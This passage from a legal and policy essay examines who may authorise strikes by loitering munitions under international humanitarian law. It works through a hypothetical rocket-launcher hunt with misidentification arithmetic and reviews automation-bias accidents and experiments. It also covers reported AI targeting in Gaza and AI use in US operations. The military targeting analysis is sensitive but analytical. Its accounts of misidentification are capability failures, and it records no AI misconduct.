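| Ordinary, under the Convention alone | Article 4(2) | No rank given; military necessity must imperatively require the attack |
| Ordinary, under the 1999 protocol | Article 6(c) | An officer commanding a battalion-sized force or larger, or a smaller one if circumstances allow nothing else |
| Special | Article 11(2) of the Convention | An officer commanding a division-sized force or larger |
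| Enhanced | Article 13(2)(c) of the protocol | The highest operational level of command, unless immediate self-defence leaves no time |

More than 130 states have joined the Convention, including the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and the United Kingdom. More than 80 have joined the 1999 protocol, including Ukraine, the United Kingdom, France and Germany, but not the United States, Russia, China or Israel. In a war between a member and a non-member, the protocol governs their relations only if the non-member accepts and applies its rules.

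The battalion commander who ordered the hunt in the launcher case is just senior enough under Article 6(c) to approve a strike on an ordinary monastery, but would have to refer the decision upwards if the monastery had enhanced protection. The division-level rule probably wouldn't apply even to a specially protected monastery, because the enemy violated its immunity first by parking a launcher there. Article 11(1) then releases the attacker from respecting that immunity for as long as the violation lasts. It doesn't require approval from an officer of any particular rank, but the attacker must, whenever possible, first ask the enemy to stop. Software could not approve the strike under either article of the 1999 protocol because it is not an officer. Nor could an operator, except perhaps one who also commanded a small unit and could not reach anyone senior.

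A lawyer for the attacker might reply that the rank rules don't apply, because the munition is aimed at the launcher and would only damage the monastery incidentally. That argument would be persuasive if the launcher were on the road outside the wall, but it is much weaker for a launcher in the courtyard, which is part of the protected site.

The battalion commander also could not easily give general permission at noon to attack the monastery. Article 6 allows an attack only if the site's function has made it a military objective and no feasible alternative offers a similar advantage. Nobody can establish either condition until someone finds the launcher, and waiting for it to drive out may be a feasible alternative. So whether the commander decides in advance or the machine decides, the munitions must either stay away from the monastery or report what they have found and wait for an answer.

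### Distinction

Officers can do part of the work of telling military targets from civilian ones days before a strike. They can pick a kind of target that civilians do not use, study how the software recognises it, and set how certain the software must be before it strikes. Trsek (2014), a US Air Force officer, considered this an advantage over human crews in the student paper *Cutting the Cord*, because a commander cannot make every crew apply the same level of certainty. An officer who lowered the level to get more strikes would remain responsible for the added risk. Trsek proposed this only for air combat and for strikes on objects such as tanks, and accepted that software might not be able to tell a fighter in ordinary clothes from a civilian.

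A high level of certainty can mislead, however. The recogniser in the launcher case correctly ignores 99% of lorries, but there are 30 lorries for every launcher, so a quarter of the vehicles it marks are lorries. Quéguiner holds that a commander may attack only when convinced, on all the information at hand, that the target is military. An attacker in doubt has to find out more, and bombing on suspicion breaks the rule of distinction. He doubts the legality of American strikes in Iraq in 2003 that relied on "relative certainty" that a senior leader was in a building. No treaty gives a percentage, but an officer could hardly claim to be convinced that a vehicle is a launcher when there is a one in four chance that it is a grain lorry.

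Articles 50 and 52 require an attacker who is in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian, and that an object which normally serves civilian purposes is not helping the enemy's military action. The United Kingdom applies the presumption about people only where substantial doubt remains, and does not let it override a commander's duty to protect the troops. That qualification matters to a soldier at a checkpoint when a car is speeding towards it. A loitering munition has no crew to protect, but its target, such as a launcher, may be about to fire on someone.

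The operator's live picture is the best source for facts that exist only at the moment of the strike, but a good view is not always enough. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq saw two American Black Hawk helicopters, mistook them for the Soviet-made type that Iraq flew, and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Trsek recounts that the crew of the radar aircraft overhead knew the helicopters were in the area but did not tell the pilots.

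The launcher hunt could fail in the same way if headquarters' report about the grain never reaches the operator. A commander who decides in advance can take the report into account when planning, but nobody sees the lorry. Software could combine the report with the video if someone enters the report and the designers have built the software to use it.

### Proportionality

Proportionality, under Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii), depends partly on the civilian harm that the attacker expects. Trsek's simple formula for the risk of misidentification shows which part of that harm a commander can estimate beforehand:

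**R = P × C**

P is the probability that the weapon picks the wrong target, and C is the consequence if it does. In the launcher case, P is 25% for a strike on a randomly chosen marked vehicle. If every lorry carried three farm workers, C would be three deaths, and R (P × C) would be 0.75 deaths per strike. A commander can work this out at noon, but by 12.35 fog may have raised P, or a lorry may have picked up nine more people, raising C to 12 for that lorry. R does not include the harm to bystanders near a real launcher.

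The military advantage of an attack changes, as does the expected harm to civilians and property, and headquarters may know more about the advantage than the operator does. Someone has to weigh the harm against the advantage, which favours a system in which the operator reports to someone who knows more about the wider situation and can still respond.

Quéguiner cites Human Rights Watch's finding that, in the 2003 war in Iraq, American estimates of civilian harm worked fairly well for targets planned in advance. For "emerging targets", which appear suddenly and may soon be gone, the staff had too little time for precise estimates, so the bombing was often disproportionate. Every vehicle in the launcher hunt is an emerging target. The finding is evidence against leaving the decision to a hurried operator, but it gives little support to having a commander decide in advance, because that commander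 does not estimate the harm from any particular strike. It does support giving operators a quick, prepared way to count the people near a target.

Several states have declared that a commander must be judged on the information available at the time. Canada adds that facts emerging later do not count. More relevant here, Belgium also counts information the commander could feasibly have obtained. The commander's initial judgement therefore becomes a weaker defence with each later strike, especially if a drone overhead could have sent new pictures.

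### What counts as one attack

Whether a commander can weigh the harm once for the whole hunt depends on what counts as an "attack". The protocol defines attacks only as acts of violence against the adversary, so the hunt could be one attack with six munitions or six attacks with one munition each.

Ten states, including Australia, Belgium, Spain and the United Kingdom, have declared that the military advantage means the advantage from the attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. The usual example is an army that wants to stop an enemy advance by destroying every bridge over a river. Destroying one bridge achieves almost nothing if the next one stands, so a pilot who weighed a single bridge against the civilians near it would always find the strike disproportionate. Some commentators infer that pilots and tank drivers should leave the weighing to the planners. A coordinated operation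 would also fall into disorder if every crew stopped to debate it. If they are right, a commander who decides in advance can make one judgement for the whole operation.

Quéguiner accepts that planners must consider the attack as a whole, but says those who carry it out cannot rely on the planners blindly. If a tank driver about to fire at a bridge sees a crowd of refugees sheltering under it, the driver must at least pause to let them leave or ask for the order to be confirmed. Article 51(5)(a) also prohibits bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town, or in a similar concentration of civilians, as a single objective. The ICRC similarly regards each engagement by an autonomous weapon as a separate attack.

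Someone who considers the whole hunt might accept the damage to the monastery in exchange for destroying several launchers, but might not accept the same damage for destroying only the one in the courtyard.

Whether the hunt for launchers counts as one attack or each strike counts as a separate attack also affects how the law treats mistakes. Proportionality concerns harm that is incidental to an attack on a military objective. If the hunt is one attack, the commander can count the lorries that the software will mistake for launchers as part of the expected incidental harm. If each strike is a separate attack, a strike on a grain lorry does not attack a military objective, so the harm it causes is not incidental. The people responsible can then defend the strike only as an honest mistake made after they did everything feasible to verify the target.

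A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war-crimes prosecutor thought that precautions that work in a very high percentage of cases are not necessarily inadequate just because they fail in a few. A maker of autonomous weapons could cite this to argue that a system should be judged by its average performance. Quéguiner replies that investigators must also examine the particular incident, and that an attacker whose precautions fail repeatedly must change them.

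The declarations by the ten states concern how to assess military advantage. They do not excuse anyone from verifying each target. The bridge example also fits the launcher hunt poorly, because destroying each launcher is useful by itself. It is therefore reasonable to let a commander count the combined advantage of strikes that depend on one another, but to require a separate check for every vehicle.

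### Precautions in attack

Planners can protect civilians in ways that someone at a screen cannot. Quéguiner gives examples from three wars. In the Second World War, the Allies bombed some factories in occupied countries after the workers had gone home. In 1991, American pilots attacked bridges in Iraqi towns lengthwise, hoping that a bomb dropped too early or too late would fall in the river. In 2003, American forces tried to bomb cities at night, when the streets were empty. A commander could similarly send the munitions out at dawn, before the grain lorries leave the farms.

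Article 57 also requires all feasible precautions in the choice of weapon. Quéguiner admits that most legal writers leave this choice to the attacker. He thinks a state need not buy the most precise weapons, but must use those it has whenever this is practically possible. Applied to munitions that can run in more than one mode, his reasoning favours none of the three divisions in advance. If an operator's approval reduces mistakes and the radio link works, the army would have to use the mode that requires approval. If trials showed that operators approved wrong targets that the software alone would not have attacked, the army would have to let the software decide, or at least let it block an attack.

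Much of the argument will be about the word "feasible". The ICRC lists the importance and urgency of the target among the factors that may affect what is feasible, and acknowledges that the matter remains controversial. When the United Kingdom signed the protocol, it defined the term partly by the success of military operations. On ratification it added humanitarian considerations, and other states have adopted similar wording. An army could therefore argue that jamming makes an operator's approval infeasible. Its critics would answer that it was still feasible to wait or to send a scout.

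When several targets offer a similar advantage, Article 57(3) also requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians least. With about nine launchers marked and six munitions available, the attacker should leave out the launchers closest to lorries and houses. That requires comparing all the launchers. An operator who looks at one vehicle at a time cannot do this well, and neither can a munition that strikes the first match it finds. Software with a shared map could make the comparison faster than a staff officer, even if an operator then approved each strike.

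Attackers must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. A precise warning might send the launchers into hiding, but a general broadcast telling drivers to keep off certain roads would help the enemy less. Quéguiner stresses that civilians who stay after a warning keep their protection. Designers therefore must not build a target profile that treats any vehicle still moving after a deadline as hostile.

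The duty to cancel is the one that suits advance decisions least. Quéguiner illustrates it with two incidents from NATO's 1999 campaign:

- On 14 April, after several strikes on a convoy in Yugoslavia, NATO's planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large columns. They suspended the attack for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. It reported military and civilian vehicles together, and NATO called off the attack.
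- A pilot who had already released a guided weapon at a radar noticed a church beside it. He steered the weapon away, and it exploded harmlessly in the woods.

In the first incident, people at headquarters noticed the problem because they knew how the enemy normally behaved, but by then the first strikes had already hit people. In the second, only the pilot could have seen the church in time, and he could act only because he still controlled the weapon. A commander who had decided everything beforehand would have missed both signs. Software could have reacted to the church if its map included it, but its designers are unlikely to have listed an unusually long convoy as a clue.

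Quéguiner also says that an aircrew that finds a protective emblem on a supposed command post should suspend the attack, report the emblem, and ask for confirmation that the target is military. The attack stays suspended unless further information confirms this. The munition Galliott and Scholz describe, which can block an attack, would similarly default to not attacking.

### Civilian objects

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. All other objects are civilian, whether or not anyone is inside them.

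A rocket launcher meets the first part of the test for a military objective by its nature, which is why the ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to objects of that kind. The second part, whether destroying it offers a military advantage, still depends on the circumstances at the time. Striking a launcher that another munition has already burned out offers no further advantage, and the blast could destroy the barn next to it. An operator might recognise the wreck, but an autonomous munition would need to be trained to identify wrecks or receive a signal from the munition that struck first.

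For lorries, the first part depends on how each one is being used, so no commander can know in advance which of the 300 will be carrying rockets at 12.20. If the hunt includes supply lorries, a person or machine has to follow each one long enough to see how its driver is using it.

Advance planning protects buildings better than a last-minute check by the operator does, but the last-minute check protects lorries better. A building that stores next year's seed looks like any other shed on a thermal camera, and an operator with two minutes for each vehicle will not discover what is inside. Staff who spent the previous week talking to local officials could know, and could put the shed on a no-strike list. A machine can follow that list perfectly, but it will not protect anything people left off it.

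Property needs separate safeguards because many proposed limits depend on detecting people. A munition that breaks off whenever it senses a person nearby would still strike an empty school it mistook for a barracks. Destroying a school can harm a village for years.

The defender also has duties. Article 51(7) prohibits using civilians as shields, and Article 58 requires feasible precautions, such as keeping launchers away from populated areas. Quéguiner explains that if the enemy deliberately parks a launcher among grain lorries, the launcher remains a lawful target, but the attacker must still take every precaution to protect the civilians. The defender's duties also limit the use of decoys. A plywood launcher in an empty field is a lawful ruse, but the defender may not disguise a farm lorry as a launcher so that the enemy strikes it.

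### The launcher case in numbers

If nobody checks the nine launchers and three lorries that the recogniser marks, six strikes at random hit 1.5 lorries on average. There are 924 ways to pick six of the 12 vehicles, and 84 of them include only launchers, so the chance of missing every lorry is about 9%. A commander who knows the test results therefore knows before launch that the hunt is about 91% likely to hit at least one civilian lorry, and would struggle to describe such a hit afterwards as an unforeseen accident.

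If an operator reviews the marked vehicles before any strike, approves every real launcher and catches 80% of the false alarms, an average of 0.6 lorries remain among 9.6 approved vehicles. Six strikes then hit an average of 6 × 0.6 ÷ 9.6, or about 0.4 lorries, and the chance of hitting at least one falls to about 32%. If the operator catches only 30% of the false alarms, an average of 2.1 lorries remain among 11.1 approved vehicles. Six strikes then hit about 1.1 lorries on average, and the chance of hitting at least one is still about 79%. Which operator is closer to reality depends on how people check a machine's work, and the next section describes experiments on this.

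The table shows what happens if the commander also cuts the number of strikes or the area. It assumes that every munition destroys what it strikes. In the small square, where scouts have seen four launchers, the munitions strike every vehicle that the recogniser marks and the operator, if there is one, approves.

| Limits on the hunt | Nobody checks | Operator catches 30% | Operator catches 80% |
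|---|---|---|---|
| 25 sq km, six strikes | 1.5 lorries, 4.5 launchers | 1.1 lorries, 4.9 launchers | 0.4 lorries, 5.6 launchers |
| 25 sq km, two strikes | 0.5 lorries, 1.5 launchers | 0.4 lorries, 1.6 launchers | 0.1 lorries, 1.9 launchers |
| 1 sq km, lorries parked | 0.12 lorries, 3.6 launchers | 0.08 lorries, 3.6 launchers | 0.02 lorries, 3.6 launchers |

A careful operator helps the army as well as the farmers, because munitions not used on lorries can be used on launchers. Caution also does little to reduce the number of launchers destroyed while there are more targets than munitions. Even if the operator who catches 80% of false alarms also wrongly rejected a fifth of the launchers, six strikes would destroy about 5.5 launchers and hit about 0.5 lorries.

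Fewer strikes reduce the total harm but not the harm for each launcher destroyed. Without a check, the attack destroys one lorry for every three launchers, whether the commander sends six munitions or two. If that ratio is excessive, capping the number of strikes does not make the attack proportionate. The operator who catches 80% of the mistaken strikes lowers the ratio to one lorry for every 15 launchers, and the small square lowers it to one for every 30 without any operator. But the small square works only if the lorries stay parked and the scouts are right.

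The same averages would hold if software did the second check, using another sensor or viewing angle, and caught the same share of false alarms. The benefit depends on whether the second check fails on the same vehicles as the first. Lorries carrying pipes may fool both the recogniser and the operator. Trials should therefore test the second check on lorries that the recogniser has already mistaken for targets, because results for lorries in general will overstate the share of those mistakes it catches.

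The recogniser has a 90% chance of marking the launcher in the monastery courtyard, and half of the marked vehicles are struck. Unless someone forbids it, there is about a 45% chance that a munition will dive into the monastery without any officer having made the decision that the 1999 protocol requires. The commander can prevent this by banning strikes there, but has to order the ban before launch. The munitions then go to the other vehicles. Without an operator's check, the ban lowers the average number of launchers destroyed only from 4.5 to 4.4 and raises the average number of lorries hit from 1.5 to 1.6.

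## Whether people can exercise the authority they are given

In the launcher case, six munitions are spread over the vehicles that an operator approves. They hit about 0.4 lorries on average if the operator catches 80% of the software's false alarms, and about 1.1 if the operator catches only 30%. The operator has the same authority to reject a target either way, but using it takes time, good information and a willingness to doubt the screen. Accident inquiries are the best evidence of how often people have all three, because investigators could compare what the machines recorded with what people believed.

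### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing the roughly 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, held the authority to fire. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), he also asked the admiral commanding the task force to agree. The admiral agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first.

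Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that military aircraft also used. It flew towards the ship and did not answer the radio warnings. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links its radar to its weapons, correctly recorded the airliner climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor, but the crew told the captain that an F-14 fighter was descending towards him.

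The misidentification of the airliner as an F-14 came from a device that reads the identity codes aircraft transmit. An operator pointed it at the airliner as it took off, but the device did not follow moving aircraft automatically. For almost 90 seconds it kept receiving signals from near the airfield, where it probably picked up a code from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator took that code to be the airliner's.

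The reported descent is harder to explain. A petty officer kept reporting that the aircraft was losing height, although his own display would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure what is happening unconsciously distorts the data to fit. The captain's adviser on air defence passed the reports on without looking at the display in front of him. The captain was watching large screens that could not show altitude in real time.

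The decision to fire came 7 minutes and 5 seconds after first detection. The investigating officer estimated that the captain, Rogers, had about 3 minutes 40 seconds of that time, while two senior officers who reviewed the report wrote "some four minutes" and "less than 5 minutes". The gunboats and a jammed gun occupied him for much of it, and the last stage of the decision lasted under a minute. Rogers showed restraint toward the aircraft, waiting when his adviser urged him to fire at 20 nautical miles.

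The admiral's agreement added little protection because he had no usable live data link and could not check the ship's reports. He relied on his confidence in Rogers and in Aegis. A second approval adds much more protection when the person giving it can check at least some of the information independently.

The error made by Captain Rogers of the Vincennes was closer to trusting the machine too little than too much, though the case often appears in discussions of excessive trust. The investigating officer thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his system's data. General George Crist thought the crew's mistaken reports that the airliner was descending might have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they were decisive. The American armed forces were investigating themselves, and they laid much of the blame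 on Iran. But their finding that the airliner never descended is hard to attribute to self-interest, because it contradicts the crew's reports and rests on the ship's recordings.

Crowe also pointed out that without the F-14 report, the aircraft would have kept its earlier label of "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have acted the same way. This default, set before the airliner took off, did much to determine the decision, because Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and somebody had to prove within minutes that this one was harmless.

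### The Patriot shootings, 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. According to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, engineers adapted the logic for the automatic mode from Safeguard. That system was built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else it could hit by mistake. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode.

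Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to manage each engagement by hand, so crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991. The Army was delighted with it after the war, but Hawley had heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft.

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The crew had the authority to fire in self-defence. Their display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them, and they had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) says that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have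 reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Most of what went wrong had happened before that minute began:

- The software's description of an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use worldwide, when a narrower one based on what Iraq had would have served better.
- The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture.
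- Nobody had loaded one of the two sets of codes that the battery could have used to recognise friendly aircraft.
- The Tornado's own identification equipment had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave the airmen no warning.

The American inquiry attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's equipment and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules without negligence, the American Forces Press Service (2004) reported. The two inquiries are compatible, but the British list explains more because it includes the broad description of a missile that led the software to classify the aircraft as one. Because the aircraft was silent, the software then had no signal identifying it as friendly.

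Commanders then wanted a second look before anything fired. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that Patriot could track a target without shooting. In April, interference caused a nonexistent ballistic missile to appear on the screens. The tactical director, who was in charge of engagements at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only meant to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own sensor and instead found and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

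According to an official summary reported in The Washington Post (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley doubts that the launch crew was ever certain it had engaged an aircraft. Either way, nobody decided to attack a jet. The director had the authority to order an engagement and used it by accident, because the standby arrangement had turned a routine order into a command to fire.

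Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calculates an error rate of 18% for American Patriot crews in that war, because two of their 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft and the other nine were against missiles. The rate per flight was far lower. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. As with the lorries in the launcher case, even rare mistakes add up when nearly everything the software detects is harmless.

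The board wanted to keep the automation. Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened its defended areas, and none caused damage or deaths. But the board recommended giving operators more control over major actions, with new software, displays and training to match. The Air Force had already gone further during the war, forbidding the batteries to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. After that, Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight, since a ballistic missile often leaves no time to ask for permission.

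### USS Gettysburg, 2024

More than two decades later, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships with drones and cruise missiles. The cruiser launched the two missiles between 11.25 and 11.26 p.m., according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). One destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected. The other passed a plane's length or two behind its target.

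Navy investigators called the USS Gettysburg captain's decision to shoot down a Navy F/A-18 "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also blamed people up and down the chain of command for relying too heavily on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated failures in the data link and in the equipment that recognises friendly aircraft, which the sailors on watch did not know was not working. Calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

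The Navy redacted much of the report, so outsiders cannot tell how much the software misled the crew and how much crew members misled one another. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of its group, so its crew would have had a poor understanding of friendly flights however well the equipment worked.

| Accident | Who held authority | What the machine showed | Time available |
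|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Captain, with an admiral's agreement | A climbing aircraft of unknown type; on a separate device, a stray military code | Under five minutes for the captain |
| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot crew, in self-defence | An anti-radiation missile | About one minute |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Tactical director at battalion headquarters | A ballistic missile that did not exist | Too little for manual control of each step |
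| Gettysburg, 2024 | Captain | No working identification of friendly jets, which the ship had classed as cruise missiles | Both shots within about a minute |

Vincennes and Gettysburg were cruisers of the same class with versions of the same combat system. Rogers, the captain of Vincennes, should have looked at his machine's data, while the captain of Gettysburg should have doubted what his machine showed. Telling both captains to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, would have helped one and harmed the other.

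### Why people supervise machines badly

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It leads people to miss problems the machine has not flagged and to follow its advice even when other evidence in front of them contradicts it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little contrary evidence within reach, so the term fits the institution that trained them better than it fits the crew. Hawley similarly argues that the crews did what the Army had taught and rewarded.

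Attention also fails, because someone who supervises a reliable machine has almost nothing to do, and people are bad at staying alert for rare events. The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". When that minute comes, the operator must also understand the whole situation, which is hard for someone who has taken no part in assessing it as it developed.

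Skills also fade without practice. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reported that the Army had admitted in a briefing that year that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied". As an automatic mode improves, people get less practice at the work they must take over when it fails.

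Designers make these problems worse if they automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. Hawley found that Patriot's developers had paid little attention to what the remaining tasks were or whether a person could do them. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators' training and procedures did not account for this. American rules had long required "positive human control" of such systems, but in Hawley's experience, officials were satisfied if anyone at all was at the console. He concludes that a highly automated weapon with a badly prepared crew is in practice a fully automated one.

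### What the experiments found

Accidents show that these failures happen but not how often, because nobody investigates when an operator rejects a bad target. Experiments can measure the rate, but the participants have usually never operated a weapon.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor gauges during a simulated flight. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the experimenters had told them the gauges were reliable.

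Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, applied findings like these to military command in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She advised against high levels of automation where time is short and conditions keep changing, because the software cannot be perfectly reliable there. She proposed automating the repetitive work and keeping people active in the decision. That would suit a hunt for launchers better than responding to a salvo of missiles, which leaves people no time to take part.

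The largest study is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received a recommendation that they believed came from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-reliance, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make operators more likely to over-rely on AI than no course would.

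*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested a choice closer to the one a drone operator faces. Students and online volunteers briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then classified one from memory and decided whether to fire. A robot gave them random advice. When the advice contradicted their answer, participants reversed it in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

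That result is discouraging for the launcher case. Suppose an operator working alone would recognise 80% of the wrongly marked lorries, but defers to the software's "launcher" label in six out of ten of those cases. The operator then catches 80% × 40%, or 32%, of the false alarms. The careful operator of the previous calculation now performs like the careless one, with the same eyesight and skill as before.

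All three experiments used civilians. Soldiers have training and know that a mistake can kill someone, which may make them more careful. But they also have superiors, comrades under fire and a culture that may reward speed, as the culture around Patriot did. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study also had no second picture to check, while a drone operator can sometimes fly round and look again. The experiments therefore show that the tendency is common and large enough to matter, but their figures cannot be applied to a trained crew.

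### Approval times in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the Gaza war officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. One described himself as no more than a "stamp of approval". The officers also said the army knew from a sample that the program was wrong in about 10% of cases.

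The Israeli army denied the substance of this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that it was lawful. Both accounts could be partly true if the army's written procedure required this examination but some units treated it as a formality. Outsiders cannot verify either account without the records of particular strikes.

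A later New York Times investigation supports part of this account. In December 2024 the newspaper reported, from military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, that an order issued on 7 October 2023 gave mid-ranking officers the authority to risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement but said its forces had acted lawfully. The investigation is evidence that commanders widened the authority to strike, but it is not a court's finding and does not confirm the 20-second figure.

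If the officers' account is right, what an officer checks matters more than how long the check takes. Suppose the program marked 100 people and was wrong about ten of them. An officer who checked only that each was male would catch the women among the ten but miss every wrongly marked man. Spending two minutes on the same question would catch no more errors. To catch those men, the officer would need information the software had not already used, such as a new report about where the person worked.

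### Ukraine, Venezuela and Iran

Human approval in Ukraine is better documented, at least as a general practice. In the typical drone crew that CSIS described in mid-2026, a commander decides whether to strike, and the pilot watches the target on a screen. The drones in Operation Spiderweb flew on to aircraft that operators had already selected. No one has proved whether Russia's V2U drone selects targets without an operator.

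A pilot who steers a single drone to a vehicle has a real chance to call off the attack, because the picture gets clearer as the drone approaches. That chance shrinks when software guides the last part of the flight or when one person supervises many drones at once. Both changes appeal to armies that are short of pilots, so human approval of strikes in Ukraine could become a weaker check without any government deciding to remove it.

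The public evidence about American operations mostly concerns which software the forces used. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Anthropic's Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. News organisations later reported its use in the air campaign against Iran that began at the end of February. A language model may be used to summarise intelligence, translate intercepted messages or rank targets, and these reports do not establish that Claude chose anyone to attack.

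Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot and when. He added that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. His statement of policy, like the Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop, does not specify how closely the human looks before deciding.

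The pace of strikes alone does not show how carefully people reviewed the targets. American forces said that they hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. If one officer had approved them all that day, the approval would have meant very little. But ten teams working in parallel would have had over 14 minutes for each target, and planners may have examined many of the sites weeks earlier. To judge the quality of the reviews, an investigator would need to know how many targets each person reviewed, what information they could see, and how often they rejected a target.

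### When an operator's approval is worth having

This evidence weakens the practical argument that an operator's approval protects civilians, in cases where time is short or the operator sees only what the software shows. A Patriot crew with one minute and a false symbol on the display, for example, could do little with its authority. The evidence does not affect Asaro's argument that a human ought to decide as a matter of principle.

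The operator's check is more valuable when the operator forms a view before seeing the machine's. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiment did better with their first answers than with those they gave after hearing the robot. A launcher hunt could apply this by showing the operator each vehicle without a label and allowing a strike only if the operator and the software both identify a launcher. This would take longer and miss some real launchers, but the operator would be less likely to simply repeat the software's judgement. Both might still mistake a lorry full of pipes for a launcher.

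Operators must also be able to reject a proposed target easily. If they have to explain every rejection to an impatient superior, they will learn to approve, and later inquiries that blame them for the system's faults will not change that habit. An army can test whether its operators are paying attention by inserting false targets in exercises and counting how many they reject.

### Whether commanders trust the machine less

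A commander who sets limits in advance does not have to decide within a minute, which is the main practical attraction of that view. There is little direct evidence that deciding early makes commanders more sceptical, and none of the experiments described above tested officers who set a weapon's limits hours before an attack. Accident records provide some indirect evidence, much of it unfavourable.

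Most of the decisions that led to the loss of the Tornado were made in advance. Officials and officers with months or years to think approved the broad description of a missile, the rules for self-defence and the training that told crews to trust the system. In 1992 Hawley had warned the Army about its use of the automatic mode. After the war, a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that his old paper had predicted everything that happened. The Army had the time and the information, but its success in 1991 had persuaded it that it did not need to use them.

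After an aircraft was lost, commanders became suspicious and put the launchers on standby. This restriction helped cause the second accident, because the officer who ordered it did not know, or forgot, how it would interact with the automatic mode. Commanders need to understand a machine just as well when they restrict it as when they let it run.

These cases probably make commanders look worse than they are. Boards investigate accidents, so they would not examine the decision of an officer who studied a weapon's test results and refused to send it near a busy road. Investigators also look for causes further up the chain of command, so they tend to find some there. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that higher rank or more time eliminates automation bias, but too thin to rank commanders against operators.

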